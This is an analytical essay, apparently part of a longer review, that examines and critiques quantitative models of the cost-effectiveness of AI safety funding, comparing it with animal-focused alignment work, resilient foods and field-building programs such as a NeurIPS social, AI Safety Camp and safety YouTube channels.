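In the same year, Dickens published a Monte Carlo model written in Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with probability distributions. It compares two uses of a dollar. One is general alignment, which he defines as getting a superintelligent AI to pursue any goal at all without killing everyone. The other is making sure that such an AI also cares about animals.

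Dickens had earlier used the 1/z rule to argue that if there is a 20% chance that an aligned AI would be bad for animals, and work on that problem gets far less than 20% as much money as AI safety, the next dollar should do more good on the animal problem. But spending on that problem is close to zero, so 1/z approaches infinity. The 2026 model instead makes the value of a dollar inversely proportional to the total cost of solving the problem.

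| Input | Dickens's value |
|---|---|
| Cost of solving general alignment | $1 billion to $1 trillion, with a 75% chance that it exceeds $32 billion |
| Chance that general alignment succeeds | 12% |
| How many times cheaper the animal problem is | 3 to 30 (90% range) |
| Field-building multiplier for animal work | 1 to 10 |
| Chance that an aligned AI is good for animals anyway | 70% |
| Harm of a bad outcome, relative to the benefit of a good one | 0.01 to 0.1 (90% range) |

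The 12% is the share of draws in which total investment exceeds the cost. If 3 to 30 and 1 to 10 are 90% ranges of lognormal distributions, the means are about 12 and 4. Animal work helps only if general alignment succeeds (12%) and the resulting AI would otherwise be bad for animals (30%). Multiplying 12 × 4 × 0.12 × 0.30 gives 1.7, which matches Dickens's result that a dollar buys 1.7 times as much progress on the animal problem, with a 90% range of 0.22 to 5.1.

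Progress on one problem may matter more than progress on the other, so Dickens also compared the two by their benefit to animals alone. By that measure, animal work comes out 2.7 times better, with a range of 0.34 to 7.9. Dickens rightly called the choice close. If early animal work attracts no further money (a multiplier of 1), general alignment comes out 1.5 times better even for animals. He chose the multiplier by intuition and thought both ends of the range plausible.

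The last input in the table could matter even more. Dickens thought a bad outcome would be much smaller than a good one, but allowed that someone could reasonably make it 100 times larger. With his 70% figure, an aligned AI does animals more harm than good on average if the bad outcome is more than about 2.3 times as large as the good one. General alignment work would then have negative value in the animal comparison, and the ratio would be meaningless.

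Dickens admits that the model treats his inputs as independent although some of them follow from the same beliefs. The model is also inconsistent about how spending leads to progress. It calculates the 12% by assuming that alignment succeeds only if investment covers the full cost. But when it compares dollars, it assumes that each one buys a proportional share of progress, whether or not the total will ever be enough. So if other funders doubled their spending on general alignment, the next dollar would buy just as much progress there as before, whereas under Cotton-Barratt's rule it would buy half as much.

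### Minimum costs, sequence and the size of the field

The 1/z rule is least reliable when a problem has a known minimum cost. Suppose making AI safe would cost at least $20 billion and, as before, at most $100 billion. If the field spends only $10 billion by the deadline, an extra $1 million has no chance of making the difference. If the field spends $25 billion, the extra $1 million has a 1 in 40,000 chance, nearly three times the chance at the same total in the example without a minimum. A donor who believes in such a minimum should therefore care a great deal about what other donors plan to do.

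The all-or-nothing assumption can also understate the value of safety research, since some of it may help a little even if the whole problem stays unsolved. Cotton-Barratt considered fields made up of many separate problems and again expected roughly logarithmic returns. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy assumed logarithmic returns for grantmaking by default but assumed more slowly diminishing returns for GiveWell, where doubling the money cuts the value of the next dollar by 23% instead of 50%.

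The rule also treats early and late money as interchangeable. A reader of the Global Priorities Project's announcement objected that people who join near the end may add very little if each result has to come before the next. One of the model's developers guessed that the resulting error was less than tenfold, because a community that ends up larger will probably have been larger all along. That reasoning seems right for a donor who helps the field grow now, but it doesn't apply to one who plans to wait and give shortly before the deadline.

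Money can also go into the wrong approach. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) presents an economic model in which success comes only from effort on good approaches, and the researcher doesn't know in advance which those are. If a field has put $1 billion into one bad approach, it has learned much less about D than the formula assumes, and a newcomer with a different idea may have better odds than 1/z implies.

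Safety research might also become much more productive in later years. *The impact you might have working on AI safety* describes a calculator in which users estimate when human-level AI will arrive, when alignment research will succeed, and how much they could speed up that research. Its announcement, *Fermi estimation of the impact you might have working on AI*, calls treating the two dates as independent "vastly inaccurate", because advanced AI could speed up safety research. If AI systems do most of that research in the last few years before the deadline, the total will be much larger, and the work people do today will be a smaller share of it.

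The field has also grown. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* estimated its size at around 300 people. Hazem uses a September 2025 count of about 1,100, of whom 600 do technical work. At Sempere's guess of $70,000 to $150,000 per person, annual spending rises from $21–45 million to $77–165 million.

If total spending has grown in the same proportion, the 1/z factor alone reduces the value of the next dollar by a factor of 3.7 compared with the old count. The overall reduction is smaller because the field is also closer to the upper limit. If that limit was 100 times the old total and has not moved, the value falls by a factor of 2.6.

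Cumulative spending is harder to estimate. Cotton-Barratt's formula for a steadily growing field gives about 6,300 person-years so far, assuming the whole field of 1,100 people has grown by 21% a year, the rate Hazem gives for the technical side. That is $0.4 billion to $1 billion at Sempere's prices. Hazem's total of 15,000 person-years would cost $1 billion to $2.3 billion, and using it divides the estimated value of each extra year of research by 2.4.

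Updating the size of the field therefore changes the results by a factor of two to four, but changing the estimate of risk removed per doubling could change them far more. Hazem's 5% is the low end of a range that a commenter on an online forum suggested. If today's research does not apply to future systems, the right figure is close to zero.

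## Models fed by expert guesses: AI safety compared with resilient foods

A rule for diminishing returns still needs numbers, and for AI safety most of them have to come from judgement. In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) used a small survey and their own estimates. Their peer-reviewed Monte Carlo model compares spending on resilient foods with spending on AI safety, which they chose because many people who work on existential risk already treat it as the top priority. Resilient foods are those that people could still produce if smoke from a nuclear war or ash from a volcano blocked the sun, such as mushrooms, seaweed, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas.

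The model measures benefit as a share of humanity's long-term potential, without putting a value on the future. The same scale covers both extinction and a nuclear war that leaves survivors with a worse future.

### Two sets of inputs

For each kind of catastrophe, the resilient foods model multiplies its yearly chance, the number of years the preparation stays useful, the share of humanity's potential lost, and the share of that loss the preparation would prevent, then divides by the cost. The model covers a full-scale nuclear war between the US and Russia, and smaller shocks that cut world food production by about 10%.

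David Denkenberger chose the inputs for one version, the survey model, and took its estimates of losses and their prevention from a poll of researchers. His co-author Anders Sandberg supplied the inputs for the other version, the expert model.

| Mean input | Survey model | Expert model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research and planning | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
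| Yearly chance of nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Potential lost in a nuclear war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 30% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of a 10% food shock | 3% | 0.9% |
| Potential lost in a food shock | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 30% | 30% |

Multiplying Sandberg's means gives a gain of about 0.5% of humanity's potential for $40 million, nearly all of it in nuclear war scenarios. The survey model gives almost 4% for $80 million, more than half of it from the smaller food shocks. The gains per dollar differ by less than a factor of four, even though the two versions' estimates of the damage a food shock does to the long-term future differ by a factor of more than 400.

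### The AI safety side

Both versions use the same AI model, which Denkenberger and colleagues adapted from the Oxford Prioritisation Project. It covers much the same questions as the Global Priorities Project's calculator.

The baseline risk is a weighted average of two estimates. The first multiplies a 16% total existential risk over the next 100 years by the share that comes from AI, 26%, which gives about 4%. The second is a direct estimate of 8%. The first gets two-thirds of the weight, so the baseline is about 5.4%. The paper defends the 26% by noting that many researchers think AI is the dominant existential risk, but a dominant risk would presumably account for more than a quarter of the total. If the share were one half, the first method would also give 8%.

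The remaining inputs convert money into a cut in that risk. The field will have about 500 researchers when dangerous systems arrive, and doubling its work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes. With logarithmic returns, the first extra researcher does 1.4 times as much as the average one. Each recruit eventually adds 2.3 people to the field, counting the recruit, and a career costs $6 million. Per dollar, the reduction in risk is

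$$\frac{0.054 \times 0.03 \times 1.4 \times 2.3}{500 \times 6{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-12}$$

or about 17 basis points per $1 billion. The simulation's 90% range runs from 0.2 to 100, so it includes the break-even point of 0.75 for matching GiveWell's bar. The calculation flatters AI safety a little, because it counts the additional recruits but not their salaries.

### The published ranking

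Less than $1 million had gone directly to resilient foods, so under logarithmic returns the next dollar is worth far more than the last dollar of a full program. The ratios below compare mean cost-effectiveness, and the percentages are how confident Denkenberger and colleagues report being that resilient foods are more cost-effective.

| Money for resilient foods | Survey model | Expert model |
|---|---|---|
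| The next dollar | 400 times AI safety (98%) | 100 times (99%) |
| The average dollar of the program | 20 times (92%) | 10 times (97%) |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times (84%) | 4 times (93%) |

The survey model has higher ratios but lower confidence because its inputs vary more. This variation raises its mean, but it also increases the share of draws in which AI safety is more cost-effective than resilient foods.

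The ratios look unreliable. Multiplying the mean inputs makes the average dollar spent on resilient foods about 280 times as cost-effective as one spent on AI safety in the survey model and 75 times in the expert model, while the published ratios are 20 and 10. One possible cause is the number of AI safety researchers, which is in the denominator. The paper gives this number a normal distribution with a 5th percentile of 90 and a 95th of 1,000. About 2% of that distribution is below zero, and draws just above zero make each researcher look extremely productive. Denkenberger and colleagues also consider the percentages more robust than the ratios.

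Scott Janzwood, a political scientist who reviewed the paper, warned that a policymaker might think the 84% came from an experiment. The figure is the share of simulated draws in which one set of guesses beats another.

### How much depends on who supplied the guesses

The survey went to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes, and eight replied. Two had co-written the paper, and four were affiliated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), the non-profit that ran the survey and works on resilient foods. Each run of the model picks one of the eight answers at random, so about half the draws for the surveyed inputs come from people connected with ALLFED. The questions also asked for the "percent mitigation" that ALLFED's work would bring, which presumes that it helps. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that these biases probably favour resilient foods.

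The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, commissioned three evaluations of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. In the most critical, *Evaluation 1 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"*, Alex Bates (2023) called the expert model "just another survey with an n of 1" and suspected that Sandberg had seen the survey results before choosing his inputs. The authors replied that he had not. Sandberg's figures are therefore a partial check on the food side, but not on the AI side, which is identical in both versions.

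The paper's robustness test has the same gap. To make AI safety more cost-effective than the next dollar spent on resilient foods, Denkenberger and colleagues had to set three food inputs in the survey model, or five in the expert model, to pessimistic values. They didn't test the AI inputs, reasoning that the Oxford Prioritisation Project had already considered that uncertainty. Bates also pointed out that they took the pessimistic values from the ends of their own ranges, and that the true values could lie outside those ranges.

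Two of Bates's other objections concern the structure of the model:

- If roughly $86 million buys the invention of a new food, the first dollar buys nothing by itself, and the 400-fold advantage disappears. The authors answered that early research and planning cost little and already raise the chance of success. That seems right for work such as telling governments which foods exist, and less so for building a pilot plant.
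- Comparing two uncertain projects with each other doesn't show that either is better than doing nothing. Food companies might develop some of these products anyway, and a weak case for AI safety would make resilient foods look good.

Bates also found it absurd on its face that $86 million could prevent around 40% of the damage from a full-scale nuclear war. The authors agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They added that they wanted to attract more money to resilient foods without taking it from AI safety.

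The same team reached a less one-sided result for a global loss of industry. *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) estimates a 50% to 88% chance that preparing for this disaster is more cost-effective than AI safety.

### Basis points as a price

At 17 basis points per $1 billion, a basis point costs about $60 million.

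In November 2021 Linch Zhang, in *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* (2021), asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum what price the movement should be willing to pay. He counted any catastrophe that would permanently destroy more than half the value the future could have had. The answers included these:

| Who answered, and how | Price of one basis point | Basis points per $1 billion |
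|---|---|---|
| A respondent who asked what loss of funding would hurt as much | $25 million | 40 |
| Zhang, for projects with solid estimates | $100 million | 10 |
| A respondent who guessed how risk would rise if money disappeared | $154 million | 6.5 |
| A respondent's gut estimate | $1 billion | 1 |
| A user called Khorton, from $5,000 for each of 7 billion lives | $3.5 billion | 0.29 |
| Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, from an interview quoted in the thread | $20 billion | 0.05 |

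The highest price is 800 times the lowest, partly because the respondents were estimating different things. Khorton estimated what the lives are worth. The respondent who arrived at $154 million tried to estimate how much risk reduction money can buy, by guessing that existential risk would rise from 10% to 10.13% if the movement lost $2 billion of its $50 billion. According to another participant, Cotra's figure was for research on faster responses to new pathogens, not for AI safety. The participant said Cotra regarded this research as a conservative lower bound and thought AI work was more cost-effective.

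Several answers fall near $100 million, but their agreement is only weak evidence for that figure. Zhang reached his partly by working backwards from a project that people had recently come to consider worth funding. Another respondent expected grants for the long-term future to be 10 to 100 times as good as global health grants, and from this derived a price of $34 million to $340 million. That respondent called this the wrong method because it assumes the cost-effectiveness that the price should help to establish. In September 2022 Zhang added a warning that his own numbers were off-the-cuff. He worried that others would base large decisions on them, and thought there were more reasons to raise the price than to lower it.

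### Microdooms

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures risk reduction per career instead of per dollar, and uses a smaller unit, the microdoom. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so 100 microdooms make one basis point. The paper's three simple models all assume that existential risk from AI is above 20%.

The first model assumes that a field of 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, with logarithmic returns. With 350 people in the field now, one more career averts 49 microdooms. The second assumes that growing the field from 350 to 10,000 people would cut the risk by 10 percentage points, and divides that cut evenly among the added people, which gives 10 microdooms each. The third assumes that the current 350 people already cut the risk by 10 percentage points, and that a tenth of them do 90% of the good. The median person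 then averts 31 microdooms, and the mean across those 350 people is 286.

The logarithmic result falls from 49 to 16 microdooms per career if the field has 1,100 people, the count Hazem uses. Converting careers to dollars adds another uncertainty. At Denkenberger and colleagues' figure of $6 million per career, 10 to 49 microdooms per career equals 17 to 82 basis points per $1 billion. At $1 million per career, near the top of Sempere's range, it equals 100 to 490 basis points per $1 billion.

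The unit is appealing because two people who disagree about how many people will ever live can still agree on a number of microdooms. But a commenter pointed out that they also need to agree on how long the danger lasts. If one of them expects high risk to last 100 times as long as the other does, the same cut in this century's risk removes a much smaller share of the total risk that person expects.

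### The choice of baseline risk

Models of AI safety use widely different baseline probabilities. Hazem's 2026 model used 0.75%, although the forecasting group it cited had published 25%. The food comparison uses 5.4%, and the microdoom models start above 20%. These figures don't all cover the same event or the same period.

Surveys of people in the field are prone to selection bias. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which polled people at a summit on existential security, noted that people who consider the danger small are less likely to become AI safety leaders. People who worry about present-day harms and call themselves AI ethicists were also unlikely to attend. The mix of employers in a sample matters too, since staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave much higher estimates than the other respondents in *Existential risk from AI survey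 results*, an older survey of 44 people.

The table changes only the baseline in Denkenberger and colleagues' model. The last two columns show how many times more cost-effective the 100 millionth dollar spent on resilient foods is than AI safety.

| Baseline risk | AI safety, basis points per $1 billion | Food advantage, survey model | Food advantage, expert model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | 2.4 | 43 | 29 |
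| 5.4% (the model's own) | 17 | 6 | 4 |
| 20% | 64 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 81 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

At 25% the two causes are roughly equal for the last dollar of the food program, with AI safety slightly ahead in the expert model. Even if an AI catastrophe were certain, the cost-effectiveness of AI safety would rise only about 18-fold, too little to overcome food's 100-fold or 400-fold advantage for the next dollar. To reject that part of the ranking, a critic has to dispute the food inputs or the tractability and cost of AI safety research.

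Changing only the baseline may also exaggerate the effect. Someone may put the risk at 25% because they think the problem is very hard, in which case they would also expect extra research to achieve less. If doubling the field's work averts 1% of bad outcomes instead of 3%, a 25% baseline gives 27 basis points per $1 billion, not far from the original 17.

### What evidence could check the inputs

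The nuclear war estimate is based at least partly on history. Denkenberger and colleagues started with a published analysis of how false alarms could lead to war, which implied a yearly chance of about 2%. They then updated it on 47 years without such a war, which lowered it to about 0.8%. Pilot projects could likewise test what resilient foods cost and how quickly factories could scale them up.

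AI catastrophe has no comparable record, and survival would be weak evidence of which forecast was right. Suppose one panel gives a 0.75% chance of catastrophe over some period and another gives 25%. If the period passes safely, the odds that the first panel was right rather than the second rise by a factor of only 1.3, because both panels thought survival likely.

A small reduction in the risk is even harder to observe. Suppose a $1 billion program lowered the probability from 10% to 9.99%. A trial with a standard 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 140 million worlds with the program and another 140 million without it.

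The size of the field is easier to check. Denkenberger and colleagues estimated that it would eventually have between 90 and 1,000 researchers. Hazem's count of 1,100 people already exceeds that range, and using it instead of 500 in the model would cut the estimated value of AI safety by more than half.

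## Counting research years: the Center for AI Safety's models of field-building

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety commissioned models that start from the number of people doing AI safety research and count the quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) that a program adds. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers three programs for people who already work in machine learning, and *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers four student programs. The modellers offer the results as a starting point for discussion, and the Center doesn't necessarily endorse every number.

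### What goes into a QARY

One QARY is 2,000 hours of research by a machine learning scientist of average ability, working now at peak productivity. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. The models convert all other research into this unit.

An hour of a professor's time counts as 10 hours of a scientist's, and an hour from an engineer or PhD student counts as 0.1 hours. The Center also judges how relevant each topic is. Research on trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in an AI system, counts 10 times as much as research on adversarial robustness, and work on "power aversion" counts 100 times as much. Some machine learning research counts for nothing. Research done a year from now counts 20% less than research done today.

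The QARYs from one participant are then

$$s \times a \times \int_0^{60} h(t)\, r(t)\, g(t)\, q(t)\, 0.8^{t}\, dt$$

where *s* is the weight for the person's role, *a* their ability, *h* the share of a full working year they spend on research, *r* the relevance of their topic, *g* their productivity relative to its peak and *q* the chance that they still work in AI after *t* years. The program's benefit is the increase in this total, summed over all participants.

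For students, *s* depends on their future careers. A student has to pursue safety research seriously, for example through an internship, then perhaps get into a top PhD program, and then find a job at a strong research institution. A field-building program can raise the chance of each step. In the models, someone who has just finished a PhD counts as 0.67 scientists, averaged over the jobs that person might get.

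### The NeurIPS social, step by step

The program with the best result is a social event on AI safety at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The published results and two figures that a reader found in the code are enough to rebuild the estimate.

1. The budget is $5,200. About half is fixed, and the rest pays mostly for the event. The model expects around 300 attendees, counting anyone who stays for more than five minutes.
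2. Many of them are professors, so the 300 people count as about 670 scientists.
3. Their ability is set to 1, the average for the field.
4. The average relevance of their later research rises from 0.206 to 0.2574, a gain of 0.0514.
5. Over 60 years, this comes to 670 × 0.0514 × 60, or about 2,100 QARYs.
6. Lower productivity, departures from AI and the time discount reduce those 60 years to the equivalent of 4.3, which leaves 150 QARYs.
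7. Dividing by the cost gives 29,000 QARYs per $1 million.

A gain of 0.0514 is equivalent to one attendee in 200 switching from irrelevant research to trojans research for the rest of their career. The estimate therefore amounts to claiming that a $5,200 party permanently redirects one or two of its 300 guests. That could be true, since a single good conversation might persuade someone to switch, but if nobody does, the benefit is zero.

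The role weights matter too. If professors counted no more than scientists, the estimate would fall by more than half.

### The results

The other professional programs are the Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize contest at a conference, and a NeurIPS workshop that gave awards for papers. The student programs are:

- the Atlas Fellowship, which gave selected high school students a scholarship and a ten-day course on rationality with some AI safety content;
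- MLSS, the Center's discontinued summer course for undergraduates;
- a well-funded student group at a top university, which is a composite of several real groups;
- stipends for undergraduates who do safety research.

The modellers compared all of these with simply paying a scientist for one year, or a PhD student for five, to work on trojans.

| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
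| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Power aversion prize (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Cheaper workshop (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Paying a scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Paying a PhD student | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
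| MLSS | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The highest estimate is about 6,000 times the lowest. But these are averages at one budget, and a donor with another $100,000 can't fund twenty more socials at the same conference. The two workshop rows show how quickly returns can fall. Cutting awards by $75,000 lowers the workshop's output by 110 QARYs, so that last $75,000 buys about 1,500 QARYs per $1 million, less than half the workshop's average. The modellers say a low score is no reason to drop a program, because a large budget would need several kinds of program.

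### Which inputs decide the ranking

The modellers published results after each stage of the calculation. All figures in this table are QARYs per $1 million.

| Program | Number of participants only | With roles and career prospects | With ability and relevance | With productivity, departures and time discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | 34,000 | 77,000 | 394,000 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | 3,100 | 6,500 | 47,000 | 3,300 |
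| Trojan Detection Challenge | 1,800 | 690 | 5,500 | 390 |
| Undergraduate stipends | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |
| Student group | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| MLSS | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |

Despite the detail in between, the programs rank in the same order in the last column as in the first, which is by how many people they reach per dollar. The social costs about $15 per participant, the workshop $200 and the prize $300. The first column implies that the stipends cost roughly $2,000 per student and Atlas about $80,000.

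The estimates assume modest changes in what professionals study. Before the Trojan Detection Challenge, contestants other than engineers spend half their research time on trojans (relevance 10) and half on topics with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. The contest moves about 2% of the time spent on those other topics to trojans, which raises the average to 5.15. Engineers, who make up a large share of the contestants, don't change topics.

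The models multiply each program's estimated benefit by the relevance of its topic, so the choice of topic can matter more than how well a program runs. The hypothetical power aversion prize costs $15,000 less than the trojans contest and produces 19 times as many QARYs, mainly because the Center considers power aversion ten times as relevant as trojans. Someone who rated the two topics equally would not find so large an advantage. The modellers say that two plausible views of relevance could give results that differ by a factor of 1,000 or more.

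By contrast, most results change little when the modellers vary fixed costs, wages or job prospects. The social is an exception because its budget is so small that higher labour costs could leave no money for guests.

### Research now or research later

The 20% discount affects the comparison between students and professionals more than any other factor. It reduces 60 years of work starting today to about 4.5 years. If the work starts in eight years, roughly when third-year undergraduates would finish a PhD, the 60 years count as 0.75. The last stage of the calculation therefore divides the estimates for professionals by about 14, those for MLSS and the stipends by about 50, and the Atlas estimate by about 70.

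*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* includes a simple hypothetical program that costs $200,000 and has ten undergraduates. They graduate in two years, and each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and working for 58 years. Before discounting, the program produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million. The 20% annual discount reduces this to 2.9 per $1 million.

The modellers defend the discount by noting that new research topics often grow exponentially at first, so someone who joins a field of three people can shape it more than someone who joins when it has 300. They consider a rate as high as 30% plausible, which would reduce the value of a career starting today by a further 37%, and of one starting in eight years by 79%.

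Other people would rather have the research later, because they think the best safety research needs more advanced AI systems to study. If each year's research is worth 20% more than the last, a research year today is worth 0.23 of a research year eight years from now, compared with six in the Center's model. The two values differ by a factor of about 26. If later research is valued highly enough, the undergraduate stipends overtake all the other programs, including the social. The modellers reply that current systems already show some of the behaviour that worries researchers, and that benchmarks and tests built today should remain useful for later systems.

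Cotton-Barratt's 1/z rule is a partial check on the Center's 20% discount rate. Under the rule, the value of extra work is inversely proportional to the total done so far. If the field grows by 21% a year, the rate Hazem gives for technical research, a research year loses about 17% of its value annually, close to the Center's 20%. But under Cotton-Barratt's formula for work with a deadline, a research year is worth the same at any time before dangerous systems arrive and nothing afterwards, so the only reason to discount is that the deadline might come first. A 20% discount would then imply a 20% chance of reaching the deadline each year, and an even chance of reaching it within about three years. Someone who expects more time should use a lower rate, which favours students.

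### What readers objected to

Several readers could not see how paying one scientist for one year could produce 84 years of research. A reply in the discussion explained that the scientist in the model has ten times the average ability and works on a topic with a relevance of 10. Multiplying these gives 100 QARYs, which the discount and slightly lower productivity reduce to 84. For the PhD student, multiplying the same 100 by 0.5 for productivity, 0.1 for the role, 5 for the years and roughly 0.5 for the discount gives 12.5, and more exact inputs give 8.7.

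One reader then searched the code for the tenfold ability factor and found every ability setting equal to 1. The factor must have entered the calculation somewhere, because the published totals depend on it, but readers should be able to find an input that accounts for nine-tenths of the result. Without it, paying a scientist would yield 17 QARYs per $1 million, about the same as MLSS, instead of 170.

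In another respect, the comparison is unfair to direct funding, because the model counts the scientist's work only during the funded year but counts changes in a social guest's research for up to 60 years. If the scientist had a 10% chance of continuing to research trojans for the rest of their career, the later work would add about 36 QARYs to the 84.

The largest dispute was over how many people change topic. One reader was surprised that a social would produce half a QARY per guest. Another asked where the numbers for the social and the workshop had come from. The modellers had asked people who ran the programs what they believed participants worked on before and after, and combined the answers with the Center's relevance weights. They argued that this input has little effect on the ranking, because their estimates of the change in relevance differ by a factor of only about 2 across the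 professional programs, while cost per participant differs by a factor of about 20. The reader wasn't satisfied, since the factor of 2 is also an intuition. This objection seems right. If a workshop, where people spend hours on safety papers, changed 100 times as many careers per guest as a social, it would be much more cost-effective, and the data don't rule that out.

*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* acknowledges that most of its inputs were "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought". It recommends that future evaluations compare participants' research records before and after a program with those of a control group.

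The models also leave out diffuse effects, such as what organisers learn or how programs reinforce each other, and any benefit outside technical research. These omissions probably lower Atlas's estimate the most, because it had broader aims. Its organisers were too busy to check the inputs, so the modellers favoured optimistic values where they were unsure, and Atlas still ranked last. Atlas cost so much per student that the missing benefits would have to raise its estimate about thirtyfold to match the student group's.

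### Following people after a program

Arb Research did try to find out what participants did next, when the organisers of AI Safety Camp commissioned it to assess their program. The camp puts newcomers into small research teams with a mentor for a few weeks. Arb's two directors are alumni of the camp, but a colleague did the assessment.

Arb looked up the publications of 101 people who had attended three online camps and found that 21 had first published on AI or AI safety afterwards. After removing people with earlier research experience, it counted eight whose careers had plausibly changed. In a separate survey, 24 of 249 former participants replied, and four called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research. If nobody else's career changed, the share is 1.6% of participants, but Arb settled on an estimate of 5–10%.

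A camp for 100 people costs between $60,000 and $300,000. Arb's estimates of the cost per new researcher are $6,000, $12,000, $30,000 and $60,000. If only 1.6% of participants became new researchers, the range would be about $37,000 to $187,000. Grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety work, were about $53,000 a year for people building their skills and $80,000 for a working researcher.

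In the comments, one of the assessment's two authors tried converting the camp's results to QARYs. He assumed that each new researcher would contribute 10 QARYs at a cost of $30,000, which gives 333 QARYs per $1 million. A commenter pointed out that with a 20% annual discount, even an endless career adds up to only five QARYs. Engineers also have to count as 0.1. The revised figure was about 75 QARYs per $1 million, and a three-year delay before newcomers start work would halve it.

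That puts the camp somewhere between MLSS and the student group, but the comparison is rough, because the figure of 75 is based on the assumption that every new researcher works on topics no more relevant than adversarial robustness. If they worked on topics with a relevance of 10, the value the Center's models give trojans research, the figure would be 750 before accounting for the delay. However, the conversion rate comes from looking at real people's careers, and none of the Center's figures do.

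Arb had no control group either, and some of the eight might have entered the field without the camp. Comparing them with rejected applicants would be difficult, because the camp accepted around 80% of applicants in 2018. MATS, a mentoring program for junior safety researchers, accepts about 15% or fewer, so it could compare applicants just above and just below its bar, as economists do with scholarships. But a commenter from MATS said it aims mainly to speed up people already heading into the field, so counting new researchers would miss most of what it does.

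A new researcher also needs a salary. If government or industry pays it, the donor who funded the training gets the later research free. If the same donors pay all the researchers, the new researcher's project replaces the weakest one they would otherwise have funded, and the benefit is only the difference in quality between the two projects. Arb considered both possibilities and could not tell whether the field had a greater shortage of researchers or money.

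*The case for AI safety capacity building work* goes further than Arb, arguing that many people now taking jobs at safety organisations would have more impact if they founded or joined groups that bring in others. Its support includes first-principles arguments and stories of how individuals entered the field. A reader of those stories noticed how often personal encouragement at workshops and in-person events had mattered, which makes the Center's result for the social a little more believable. However, the stories come from people who joined, and a conversion rate also requires counting those who went to similar events and did nothing afterwards.

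### Buying attention

The measure used for public outreach is even further from a count of researchers. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Austin (2025) compared channels by quality-adjusted viewer minutes per dollar. They multiplied a video's views by its length and the share of it that people watch, then by three judgements of quality: who the audience is, how faithfully the video conveys its message, and how well that message fits AI safety. Austin works at Manifund, a funding platform where some of the most popular projects have been AI safety videos, and he wanted better estimates of what they achieve.

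The quality weights are subjective. Abramovitch rated the YouTuber Robert Miles highly after asking about 50 people which AI safety creators they liked best. The weights matter less for some channels, such as Rational Animations, which spends more than all the others combined and ranks eighth with or without them.

Mox's promotional page *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* puts the average return at about 120 viewer minutes per dollar, so $1 million would buy 2 million hours of viewing. To match the Trojan Detection Challenge's 390 QARYs per $1 million, videos would have to produce one QARY for every 5,100 hours watched. An average researcher who starts in five years and works on something as relevant as adversarial robustness is worth about 1.5 QARYs, so the videos would need to create one such researcher for every 22,500 people who watch a 20-minute video to the end.

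Nobody has measured whether they do. Critics of the YouTube estimate also noted that it measures what people watch, not what they do afterwards. One video creator said that many people in AI safety name Miles as their way into the field. This is some evidence about careers, but it doesn't show how many would have found another way in. 80,000 Hours, which also makes videos, guessed that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. It argued that even the low end compares well on cost with other programs it considers worthwhile. The guess spans a factor of 100, and converting either end into a number of researchers would still require knowing how many readers change careers.

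A viewer who votes differently or supports regulation may also reduce risk, but produces no QARYs.

### From a research year to a reduction in risk

The relevance weights are the closest these estimates come to measuring how much risk a research year removes, but they only rank topics against each other. They must also account for everything else that matters about a piece of research, including any chance that it does harm.

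Other models can be used to convert QARYs into risk reduction for a rough test, although they were not designed to be combined. With Hazem's 5% per doubling, one extra research year removes about five millionths of the risk. If the baseline risk is 10% and a QARY equals one such year, the NeurIPS social's 150 QARYs remove 0.7 basis points of existential risk for $5,200. That is about $7,000 per basis point, roughly 750 times cheaper than the $5.4 million that Sempere thought funders should eagerly accept.

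A price that low suggests a mistake. The unit may explain part of it. If typical safety research is 10 to 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness, then a QARY is worth only a tenth to a hundredth of a typical safety research year, and the price per typical year rises to between $70,000 and $700,000. The social would still look at least seven times better than Sempere's bargain. Either Hazem's 5% is too high for this purpose, or the social does not redirect one or two careers.

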